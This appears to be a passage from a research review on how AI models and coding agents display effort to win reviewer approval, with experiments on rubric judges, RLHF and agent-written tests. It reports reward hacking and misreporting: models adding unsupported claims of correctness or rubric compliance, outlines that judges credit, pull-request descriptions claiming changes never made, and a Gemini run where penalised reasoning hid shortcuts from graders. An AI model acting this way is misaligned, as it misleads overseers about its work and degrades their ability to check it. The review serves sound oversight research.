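If models do pad when unsure, less of the padding is overjustification. In the invented example, the share of padding's effect that corrected unwarranted doubt equaled the model's accuracy. If a model padded only the answers it was unsure of, and 30% of those were right, most of the padding's effect would be to make wrong answers look better.

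Reward models may also encourage agents to appear confident by leaving out honest doubts. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. Padding a correct answer is overjustification because it takes extra time to read. Leaving out an honest doubt can raise a reader's confidence without taking that time, but it misleads the reader whenever the answer is wrong.

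### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| Possible cause of longer answers | What to change or compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers doubt good short answers | Tell reviewers which answers are correct | They stop preferring the longer version |
| The extra words help | Tell reviewers which answers are correct | They still prefer the longer version |
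| The reward model exaggerates | Show the trained model's answers to the original reviewers | They favour length less than the reward model does |
| The training formula favours length | Stop dividing by length | Wrong answers stop growing |
| The rubric leaves out the cost of length | Give more weight to avoiding errors and padding | Answers grow less with the same judge |
| The model pads when unsure | Compare many answers to the same question | Answers are longer when the model is less confident |

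Telling reviewers which answers are correct would be the most direct test of overjustification. In the invented example, with β = 1, a reviewer who can't check the answer prefers the padded version of a correct answer 82% of the time. Once the reviewer knows that both versions are correct, the short one is worth 10 and the padded one 9, and the preference for the padded version falls to 27%. If it stayed at 82%, the reviewer would have to be getting something from the extra words besides reassurance.

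The researchers would also need to include wrong answers. Reviewers who can't check might choose the padded version of a wrong answer as often as that of a correct one, and that preference would also disappear once they knew the answer was wrong. The researchers could use only the correct answers to measure how much of the preference for length was overjustification.

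## How does overjustification show in agents' reports and checks?

An agent can display its work by describing it or by doing extra work that a reviewer will see, such as running more tests. Describing work usually takes less effort than doing it, and a model can learn to write the description instead of doing the work.

### Claims in place of answers

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing small Qwen models for training on a rubric reward. In both, a larger teacher model saw the rubric for each question but the small model didn't. In the copying recipe, the teacher was instructed to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and the small model learned to reproduce the teacher's complete answers. In the matching recipe, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word.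 Each small model then trained on the rubric reward, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

After 600 steps of this training on science questions, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the rubric. Such phrases appeared in 75.2% of answers from the copying recipe and 1.7% of those from the matching recipe. The researchers then had the judge grade the flagged answers again, giving no credit for such claims alone and quoting the text that supported each point of content. The copying recipe's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the matching recipe's fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. Only the flagged answers could lose marks, so those from the copying recipe lost about 0.57 each on average.

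One question required a derivation from statistical physics. The copying recipe's answer claimed to cover the full derivation, to be "at least 7000 words long" and to meet the rubric, and the judge gave it a perfect score. (By default, the judge could read only 8,192 tokens, too few for 7,000 words of ordinary English.) The matching recipe's answer contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The recipes scored much closer together on questions that the models hadn't trained on. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded these answers and also gave no credit for bare claims. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the copying recipe scored 0.682 and the matching recipe 0.735. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.815 and 0.829. So the fall to 0.404 shows how badly a training score can go wrong, but not how the copying recipe usually performs.

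Most of this is inflation, because the judge could read the whole answer and had no hidden derivation to learn about. A sentence announcing a complete derivation only made the judge overrate the answer, by about 0.43 on average if we take the second grading as the true value.

A claim can still start out as overjustification. Suppose an answer has room for ten sentences, and each sentence of content is worth 1. A careless judge misses three of the points in a full answer and gives it 7. If the model replaces one sentence with a claim that the answer is complete, and the judge believes it and gives 10, the true return falls by 1 to 9 and the apparent return rises by 3 to 10. The loss and the gain add up to 4, and 3 of that comes from the judge no longer underestimating the answer.

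But the claim now earns full marks by itself, so the other nine sentences don't raise the score and training doesn't reward keeping them. An answer made only of claims is worth 0 but still appears to be worth 10. The total is now 13, and 10 of that is added overestimation.

Something similar happened in a separate run of the copying recipe, in which the teacher had instructions to write a complete answer but not to maximise its score. The small model began to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, but did neither. The judge still gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, 42.6% of answers had at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The average score fell from 0.677 to 0.362 when a second grading required the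 content to be present.

The outlines resemble overjustification in that display has replaced content. They differ in that the judge ends up with a less accurate view of the facts, not a more accurate one. The outlines seem to exploit a weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues also found when they sorted 53,447 criteria that their training judges had wrongly credited. In 21.1% of cases, the judge had checked only whether the answer touched on the right topic.

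Once claims or outlines reliably earn full marks, they are hard to remove through training. In the run with claims, all eight answers to a question got full marks 41.2% of the time, and in those cases the rubric score didn't favour answers with content over answers without it. Wang and colleagues suspect, but didn't separately test, that the teacher's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the small model copied and the judge then rewarded. The outlines appeared after they removed the instruction to maximise the score from the teacher's prompt, which suggests that changing the prompt can change the form of the display without fixing the judge.

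### Earlier sightings of self-praise

A year earlier, Meta researchers saw the same behaviour when they used a rubric reward to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AdvancedIF*). In early experiments, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge gave it undeserved credit.

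They trained the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The first required the response to be free of odd artifacts "such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second required it to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence. In their main set-up, an answer earned a reward only if it met every criterion, so one boastful sentence could lose the whole reward.

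He and colleagues write that the added criteria fully solved the problem. They read the outputs and found that the artifacts and overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria, but they give no counts. The criterion aimed at display also names only one form of it, self-evaluation, so it might well have missed the outlines in the later study, which contain none.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, based their defence on tricks they had seen their model use. Early in training, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected answers with suspiciously high scores, sorted the tricks into recurring patterns, and wrote a separate rubric against them for all later training. Their system also allows a veto, so failing such a rubric can cancel the rest of the score. They report that training then ran longer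 without the sudden jumps in reward that had previously forced them to stop. This approach can catch unfamiliar forms of display, but only after the model has started using them and someone has noticed.

### Approval without correctness

Human reviewers, like automated judges, can believe unsupported assurances. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it measured both what people approved and what was correct.

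Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. After the models were trained, reviewers approved more of their work, although it was hardly more often correct. For questions, the reward came from a model built either from general chat preferences or from people's judgements on the same task. For programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the reviewers tended to check code.

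We can use these results to ask which failure occurred. The approval rate minus the share of work that is correct equals the share that reviewers wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject. Lang and colleagues' theorem is based on this equation, with correct work worth 1 and incorrect work worth 0. The reviewers' error rate is the sum of the wrongly approved and wrongly rejected shares. If we treat correctness as unchanged, we can calculate the change in each share from the published figures. All changes are in percentage points.

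| Task and training reward | Approval | Reviewer errors | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | 0.0 |

If the models had learned to overjustify, reviewers would have become more confident in correct work and rejected it less often. Wrongful rejections fell by one point in one setting and rose by almost five in another. Any small improvement in correctness would make those figures slightly worse. Almost all of the extra approval therefore went to incorrect work.

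The reviewers' comments fit this. On the reading task, the trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and argued for them consistently. On the programming task, they wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and passed the reviewers' own tests. The models learned to persuade without giving anything up, since their correctness hardly changed.

### Pull requests as final reports

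Coding agents often present finished work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project, with a description of those changes. For someone who doesn't read the code, the description serves as the agent's final report.

In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot wrote especially long descriptions. OpenAI's Codex used more headings and lists, and made smaller code changes. Developers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, 59.0% of Claude Code's and 43.0% of Copilot's.

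This order is the opposite of what we might expect if long descriptions won approval. But the agents worked on different tasks in different projects, and smaller changes are easier to accept. Merging is also a poor measure of what a reviewer thought of the description. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were closed or merged within about a minute, so many developers had probably decided before the pull request existed. Reviewers commented on only 22% of pull requests across all five agents.

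Descriptions can also be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull request descriptions on whether their length, the file types they mentioned and the kind of task they described matched the changes. They classed 406, or 1.7%, as clear mismatches. But in a hand-labelled sample, about a quarter of the descriptions the score flagged were not mismatches, and it missed 45% of the real ones.

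The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Claiming nonexistent work is inflation if someone believes the claim. Leaving out real work hides effort, which an agent that had learned to make all its effort visible wouldn't do.

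Developers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. This gap may overstate how much false claims reduce the chance of approval, because most of it comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches. Developers accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and for titles that mark the work as unfinished, so some mismatches may be abandoned drafts that nobody could have mistaken for finished work. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, which is still a substantial difference. In the full data, a difference remained after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size of change.

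Overjustification would easily pass a check like this, because an accurate account of a dozen unnecessary tests matches the code. Neither study measured whether descriptions were longer than reviewers needed. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same change with either a short or a long accurate description, then recording how long they took, how many faults they found and whether they approved. If the long description led reviewers to approve good code more often but didn't help them find faults, they would be spending the extra reading time on a display of effort.

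### Tests that agents write

The evidence on actions is better, because researchers can change how much an agent tests and see what happens. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, started with six models from 2025 that had each attempted the same 500 bug-fixing tasks.

| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved |
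|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that wrote tests most often solved the fewest tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote almost no tests and solved nearly as many tasks as the best model. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tests are useless. But a reviewer who judged these models by how often they wrote tests would have ranked them inaccurately. When agents did write test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. This fits the earlier evidence that heavy testing is often a sign of difficulty.

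The researchers then changed the instructions for four of the models, telling two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent switched | Tasks solved, before and after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
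| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

The changes in token use are statistically significant for every model except Gemini, but none of the differences in solved tasks is. Over the 500 tasks, GPT-5.2 read about 11 million more tokens and wrote about 2.4 million more, yet it solved the same number of tasks, because it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved.

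The results don't establish that the tests were for show. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the results as equal, because the uncertainty is too wide. Without tests, Kimi might solve anywhere from 32 fewer to 6 more of the 500 tasks. On the 713 tasks where Kimi or DeepSeek stopped writing tests, the two models lost 91 solutions and gained 59, a larger gap than in the overall totals. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because DeepSeek had originally written tests more often on the tasks it solved, and a second attempt at solved tasks will fail on some by chance.

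The experiment changed more than the tests, because some of the original runs used different versions of the software that operates the agent. Each model also attempted each task only once under each instruction. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or check their code in other ways.

### Why agents check without an audience

Even a test that achieves nothing may have a cause other than a reviewer's approval. The standard instructions in this experiment advised the agent to test edge cases, so an agent that did so was following them. Models also learn from human-written code, which includes tests.

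The contents of the test files suggest another reason. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and 5 that checked one automatically. The other four models that wrote enough tests to analyse also wrote more print statements than checks. Printing a value helps an agent find out what a program does, but an agent that wanted a reassuring log would do better to write checks that pass.

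Training can also reward checking when there is no reviewer. If a program scores an agent only on whether its fix passes hidden tests, the agent can improve its score by catching its own mistakes, but not by looking careful. Similarly, a reasoning model can improve its score by working through a mathematics problem twice when a rule marks only the final answer. The second pass may be wasteful, since such a rule usually doesn't penalize extra words.

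The way agents test code looks more like display. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests made with agents' help add tests more often than those people write alone, but change or delete existing tests less often. The study detected no difference in how well tests covered the new code. Reviewers can notice a new test more easily than a repaired old one, so an agent trained on approval might favour new ones.

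The paper gives a simpler explanation, which is that an agent can write a new test from the change in front of it, but to revise an old test it has to work out what the test was for and whether anyone still needs it. Developers may also tell agents to add tests, or assign them tasks that need new ones. The study tested none of these explanations, and each predicts the same pattern as the explanation that agents are displaying effort.

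### Telling display from care

The most direct way to test whether a check is useful is to remove it and see whether the results get worse. Chen and colleagues came close to doing this, but detecting small effects takes far more data. If stopping tests really lowered Kimi's success rate by 2.6 percentage points, as in their sample, researchers would need about 2,300 paired tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also need to measure more than whether the bug is fixed, because a test that stays in the project can catch later mistakes.

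However, removing a check can't show why the agent runs it. An agent may run a useless check out of habit or because it was instructed to, and it may have learned to run a useful one because reviewers liked it. To find out whether approval produced the behaviour, researchers would have to change what the reviewer sees during training and test whether the behaviour changes.

As with padded answers, the more informative change is to tell the reviewer whether each fix works. Hiding the tests would not be enough. If the reviewer can't see the tests or tell whether the fix works, the agent isn't rewarded for being careful, so useful tests might disappear along with useless ones.

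Suppose a working fix is worth 10, and running a test raises the chance of one from 70% to 90% but takes time worth 0.5. Testing then raises the average true return from 7 to 8.5, after subtracting the time. A reviewer who knows which fixes work will, on average, give a higher rating to the agent that tests, even without seeing the tests. With this reviewer, the demonstrated fix in the earlier bug example would lose its advantage, because the demonstration only removed the reviewer's doubt.

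Training the same agent with differently informed reviewers should therefore separate the two kinds of test:

| What the reviewer knows | Tests that only reassure | Tests that prevent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the tests, but not whether the fix works | Continue | Continue |
| Sees neither | Stop | Probably stop |
| Knows whether the fix works | Stop | Continue |

These predictions assume that the reviewer notices the time the tests take. Otherwise nothing in training discourages useless tests, and an agent that already runs them might continue.

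No published experiment appears to have varied how much of an agent's work a reviewer can see. The closest studies change the judge of written answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with a weak judge and a strong one, and He and colleagues added and removed grading criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a judge known biases so that researchers can watch a model learn to exploit each one. All three change how the judge grades, not how much of the work it can see. The claim that real agents run extra tests because reviewers can't see whether the work succeeded is therefore still a prediction from theory.

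An easier experiment would be to tell a trained agent that nobody will read its log. If it then tested less and failed no more often, that would suggest the extra tests were for show. If it tested as much as before, the result would be hard to interpret, because a habit that approval produced during training could easily persist without a reviewer.

Developers who only want to know whether a check is worth keeping can compare its cost with the chance that it leads to a correction, multiplied by the loss that the correction would prevent. If an undetected bug would lose $10 and a test run costs $0.10, the test is worth running only if it leads to a correction more than once in a hundred runs. The first test of a new fix may well do that, but repeating it on unchanged code almost never will, unless the test gives different results by chance.

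Logs give only a rough idea of how often checks catch a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' data, about a fifth of the commands that ran new test files ended with an error. Some of those errors came from a faulty set-up rather than a faulty fix, and an agent can also spot a mistake in a printed value when the command reports no error.

A better way to judge tests is to break the code on purpose and see whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this on test-writing tasks and also checks whether the agent wrote the requested tests. Stronger models wrote fewer but more precise tests that caught the right failures, so a reviewer who counted tests would have preferred the weaker models.

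Even with good measurements, whether writing tests is worthwhile depends on how much an error matters. If the difference in Kimi's results is real, writing tests nearly doubled the tokens it read and raised the number of solved tasks by about 4%. That could be worthwhile for a company whose developers would otherwise spend hours on each of those bugs, but not for someone fixing typos on a personal website.

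## What reduces costly display without leaving reviewers uninformed?

A developer who forbids an agent from spending effort on display can make the agent worse, because the reviewer still has doubts and the agent can no longer use the display to answer them.

### Forbidding the display

In the NumPy example, a reviewer with a trust of 0.1 trains an agent that turns on verbose logging. When the installation succeeds half the time, this agent has a true return of 2.5, compared with 3 for one that installs NumPy quietly. If the developer removes the verbose setting to recover the 0.5 difference, the agent can only install NumPy quietly or skip it. Quiet installation appears to the reviewer to be worth 0.75 and skipping appears to be worth 1.5, so training produces an agent that skips NumPy. The true return falls from 2.5 to 1.

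The reviewer's opinion is also less accurate. They rated the verbose agent correctly but overrate the new agent by 0.5. Because the new agent also looks better than the quiet agent, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

More trust wouldn't fix the ban, because skipping would still look better than quiet installation. So whenever the ban changes the agent's behaviour, the agent switches from verbose installation to skipping, and the difference in value between the two is lost. This loss is p(6 − r) − 1, where p is the chance that the installation succeeds and r is the logging penalty. For r = 1, the loss is 1.5 if the installation succeeds half the time and 3.5 if it succeeds 90% of the time, so the ban does more harm when the agent is more reliable.

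A penalty on verbose logs has the same weakness. In this example, subtracting up to 2 points from the score of each verbose success changes nothing, and subtracting more makes the agent skip NumPy.

It works better to give the agent a cheaper way to show the same thing. If a one-line confirmation takes only 0.1 off the value of a success, an agent that prints it has a true return of 2.95, and the reviewer can see that the work is good. Training prefers this to both verbose logging and skipping, provided that nobody can print the line without installing NumPy. (Above a trust of 0.39, skipping still wins.)

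*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's public account of its safety work on the model, describes a related problem in a real training run. Google meant to penalise shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly, but by accident the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

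Together, these figures imply that every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to signs of shortcuts, not confirmed cases, but it suggests that the penalty changed the model's wording far more than its behaviour.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small, though, and no production model came out of it.

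The Google result shows that when developers penalise the visible sign of a behaviour, the sign can disappear while the behaviour continues, and reviewers then know less than before. The result is not a case of overjustification, in which an agent advertises its good work, because a model that mentions a shortcut is admitting a fault.

### Letting reviewers see more

The most direct remedy is to give reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's choices. In the NumPy example, the computer could list the installed packages at the end of every run. The reviewer would then rate skipping at 1, verbose installation at 2.5 and quiet installation at 3, regardless of their level of trust, and training would select the quiet agent.

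Reading the list might reduce the value of each run by 0.1. The reduction is the same whichever policy produced the run, so no agent can gain by behaving differently. By contrast, an agent that prints a verbose log gets a better rating by making the reviewer read more.

A package list works because reviewers can find their answer in it, but few tasks have such a simple record. A full log of a bug fix shows every command, but it may not show whether the fix breaks something in a rare case, and someone has to read it. Even then, seeing every step helps some judges far more than others, as Mohammadi's support-desk test showed.

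Complete inspection is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing it with ordinary ratings, an idea they take from Mallen and Belrose. The mixing needs some care, because simply averaging the scores can require complete inspection of most runs. If reviewers score each attempt directly and inspect a random share of runs completely, and the developer averages all the scores, then at a trust of 0.1 the reviewers would have to inspect more than 78% of runs before quiet installation scored higher than verbose logging. At a trust of 0.9, they would have to inspect more than 58% before it scored higher than skipping.

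The developer can do much better by using the inspected runs to correct for the others. If reviewers inspect one run in ten, the developer multiplies the error found in each inspected run by ten and adds the result to that run's score. For example, a silent success at a trust of 0.1 scores 1.5 but is worth 6, an error of 4.5. Its score stays at 1.5 nine times in ten and becomes 46.5 one time in ten, so it averages 6, the correct value. The same arithmetic works for any policy and any level of trust.

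Inspecting only a fraction of runs makes the average score noisier. To estimate the quiet agent's average with a standard error of 0.25, the developer would need about 144 runs if reviewers inspected all of them, but about 1,600 if they inspected a tenth. The second approach lets the developer spread roughly the same number of inspections (160 instead of 144) over many more runs, though it doesn't save any inspections here. This suits training, where runs usually cost much less than a reviewer's time. Reviewers must also choose the runs at random after the agent has finished, or it could learn which ones to do properly.

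A reviewer could also ask for evidence only when in doubt. The doctoral student's advisor, for example, could hear a short account of last week's work and ask about anything that seemed unclear, which would leave most of the hour for planning.

An AI agent's answers are harder to rely on, because an agent can say it installed NumPy when it didn't. Lang and colleagues compare the problem to eliciting latent knowledge, the unsolved problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Researchers would have to work out what the agent believes and translate its concepts into ones the reviewer uses. Where a command can settle the question, the reviewer should run it instead of asking the agent. Trying to load NumPy takes a second, and the result doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

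### Modelling what the reviewer believes

Developers can also leave what reviewers see unchanged and change how training interprets their ratings. When a reviewer gives a silent log a low rating, standard training treats it as a rating of what the agent did, while a belief-aware system treats it as a rating of what the reviewer thinks the agent probably did.

At a trust of 0.1, the reviewer's choices show that a silent log appears to be worth 1.5. The system knows that the reviewer sees a 10% chance of a quiet installation and a 90% chance that the agent skipped NumPy, so

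0.1 × (value of quiet installation) + 0.9 × (value of skipping) = 1.5.

Other runs determine one of the two unknowns in this equation. If NumPy fails visibly after the agent has installed Python, the run is worth 0. If the agent tries to install NumPy without Python, the installation fails and the run is worth −1. Installing Python must therefore be worth 1, and a run that stops there must also be worth 1. A quiet installation is then worth (1.5 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 6, which is correct.

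Lang and colleagues tested this on their software examples with the same simulated reviewer as before. They gave the learner the reviewer's exact beliefs and repeated each training run ten times, with the same result every time. The table shows the true return of each trained agent.

| Task | Reviewer's belief | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds half the time | Suspicion 0.5 | Tries and hides errors: 3 | Tries and hides errors: 3 | 3.5 |
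| CUDA, succeeds a tenth of the time | Suspicion 0.9 | Tries openly: −2.5 | Stops: 1 | 1 |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time | Trust 0.9 | Skips: 1 | Installs quietly: 3 | 3 |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time | Trust 0.1 | Installs verbosely: 2.5 | Installs quietly: 3 | 3 |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four cases (both NumPy cases and the second CUDA case), while standard training found it in none. The researchers attributed the CUDA success to luck.

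The CUDA cases are harder because the reviewer's ratings don't contain enough information to determine the value of each kind of success. When CUDA installs correctly, the log is the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Both kinds of success are worth 11. But a reviewer who thinks them equally likely would give the same ratings if a success were worth 1 with error hiding off and 21 with it on, since the average is still 11. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would produce an agent that hides its errors.

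Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to trajectories' values that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that average to zero under the reviewer's beliefs, whatever the reviewer observes. In the NumPy example, the only such change is zero, so the ratings determine the values. More ratings of the same kind can't remove any ambiguity that remains, and the paper includes a case in which a belief-aware learner could end up with a worse policy than standard training would produce.

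The learner also needs to know the reviewer's beliefs. The paper proves that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. However, a small error can still change which policy the learner chooses. If the reviewer's trust is 0.1 but the learner assumes 0.2, it infers that a quiet success is worth 3.5 instead of 6 and goes back to verbose logging. In this example, the learner makes that mistake whenever it assumes a trust above 0.125. If the real trust is 0.9, no overestimate causes that mistake.

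Even when the method works perfectly, it gives the reviewer no new information. A distrustful reviewer still underrates the quiet NumPy agent, and still suspects the other agent of hiding a failure when it correctly stops after the drivers. Training no longer rewards the agent for displaying its work, but a customer with the same suspicions may stop using the agent or demand the verbose logs anyway.

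Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole trajectories with more realistic beliefs about features, the general properties that a person cares about. Their example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Reviewers watching a video sometimes gave the hand credit because they thought it had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. A system that knew what the reviewers believed could learn from this that grasping the ball is good, rather than hovering in front of it.

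The bug-fix example shows how this could deal with overjustification. The two relevant features are whether the bug is gone and whether the report contains a long demonstration. A developer who sees a one-line report is 70% sure that the bug is gone, and rates the run 7 points above one in which nothing happened. A developer who sees the demonstration is certain, and rates the run 8 points above it. If these beliefs are known, the system can calculate from the first rating that a fix is worth 10 points, and from the second that the demonstration subtracts 2. It can then score what the agent actually did, giving 10 points to a fix with a one-line report and 8 to a fix with a long demonstration, so training favors the one-line report.

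The calculation needs both reports. If the developer had only ever seen one-line reports, the ratings would contain no information about what a demonstration takes away. Lang and Forré prove more generally that ratings determine a person's values if the beliefs the person forms across all observations span every combination of features that can occur.

Nobody has a list of the features a reviewer uses, so Lang and Forré also examine when a substitute would be adequate. The substitute must be able to represent every set of values and ratings that the reviewer's true features allow. They propose building one from the internal representations of large models, because researchers can already map these to concepts that people understand. The paper is theoretical, and its preliminary proposal has not yet led to a working system.

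A practical version would have to determine both what the reviewer believed and what really happened in each run. In the example, it would have to detect that the bug is gone when the developer is only 70% sure. A system that could reliably detect this could also report it to the developer, who would then have no reason to reward a demonstration.

### Taking length out of the score

There is much more practical work on correcting reward models for length. A simple correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each word, which assumes that every extra word raises it equally. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small second model to learn how a reward model's scores depend on length.

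They first train an ordinary reward model on people's choices, including any length bias those choices contain. They then train the second model, which can fit any curve, to take only an answer's length and output numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. In their experiments, the curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight fall in some cases. A fixed deduction per word would therefore keep penalizing answers for added length after it had stopped raising their scores.

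In the last stage, the reward model trains again to predict which answers people chose, while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the second model's numbers. The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, so that the second can find any length bias that remains.

The researchers trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on a public set of conversations. They then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, trained a language model on the new labels, and had GPT-4 compare the language model's answers from before and after this training.

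| | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, corrected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy overall | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Average answer after training, in tokens | 254 | 174 | 267 | 189 |
| Win rate, adjusted for length | 58.6% | 62.2% | 57.4% | 59.5% |

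The ordinary Gemma reward model agreed with people slightly less than half the time when they had chosen the shorter answer. The correction is useful for ordinary chat. It fixed most of this imbalance with little change in overall accuracy, and the language models' answers became about 30% shorter while winning more often.

It does much less about the cause of overjustification. In the earlier padding example, a reader who couldn't check a correct answer rated the short version 6 and the padded version 7.5. A correction that removed the whole difference would score both at 6. The model would then gain nothing by padding, but it would also gain nothing by being brief, even though padding lowers the answer's true value by 1. Scores that ignore length leave out the time a reader spends on the padding.

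The correction also leaves the reader no better informed. A correct short answer still gets the same 6 as a wrong short answer, so the model has no more incentive to be right than before. And if some of the extra words were real evidence, such as a derivation that the reader could follow, the correction may remove credit for those too. Zhao and colleagues also warn that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and sometimes ask for them, so a reward model whose scores don't correlate with length may not match what people want.

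Such a correction mostly doesn't affect display in an agent's actions, like the hopeless CUDA installation, because those actions add little text.

### Changing what the rubric rewards

When a judge model scores answers against a rubric, developers can write rules about display into the rubric. The criteria that He and colleagues added covered verbose self-evaluation. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 describes a similar grading rule against explicit self-justification, where an answer argues for its own quality.

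A rule like this is safer than the ban on verbose logging if it covers only sentences that contain no evidence. An agent can write "This answer meets every requirement" after any answer, good or bad, so a reviewer loses nothing when it is removed. "I checked that the customer was eligible" also makes the agent look good, but it reports a step that someone could verify and that the reviewer may have no other way to learn about. A judge that treated both as self-justification would punish agents for informing reviewers. It might also punish an honest admission of doubt, since that also comments on the answer's quality.

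Rubrics can encourage display without anyone intending it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rubric for a medical question that asks only for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. One criterion requires two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice each. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Another requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. A model that tries to satisfy all 16 criteria will write far more than a parent needs.

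Yang and colleagues leave the criteria unchanged but drop a random share of them from the score at each training step. All the answers to a question at that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra judging, because the judge already grades every criterion in a single call. It is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted list, from reliably raising the score, while still giving a high score to an answer that is better in many ways.

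They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. The stronger judge is about 20 times as expensive, which is why it didn't do the training. These are its scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
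|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

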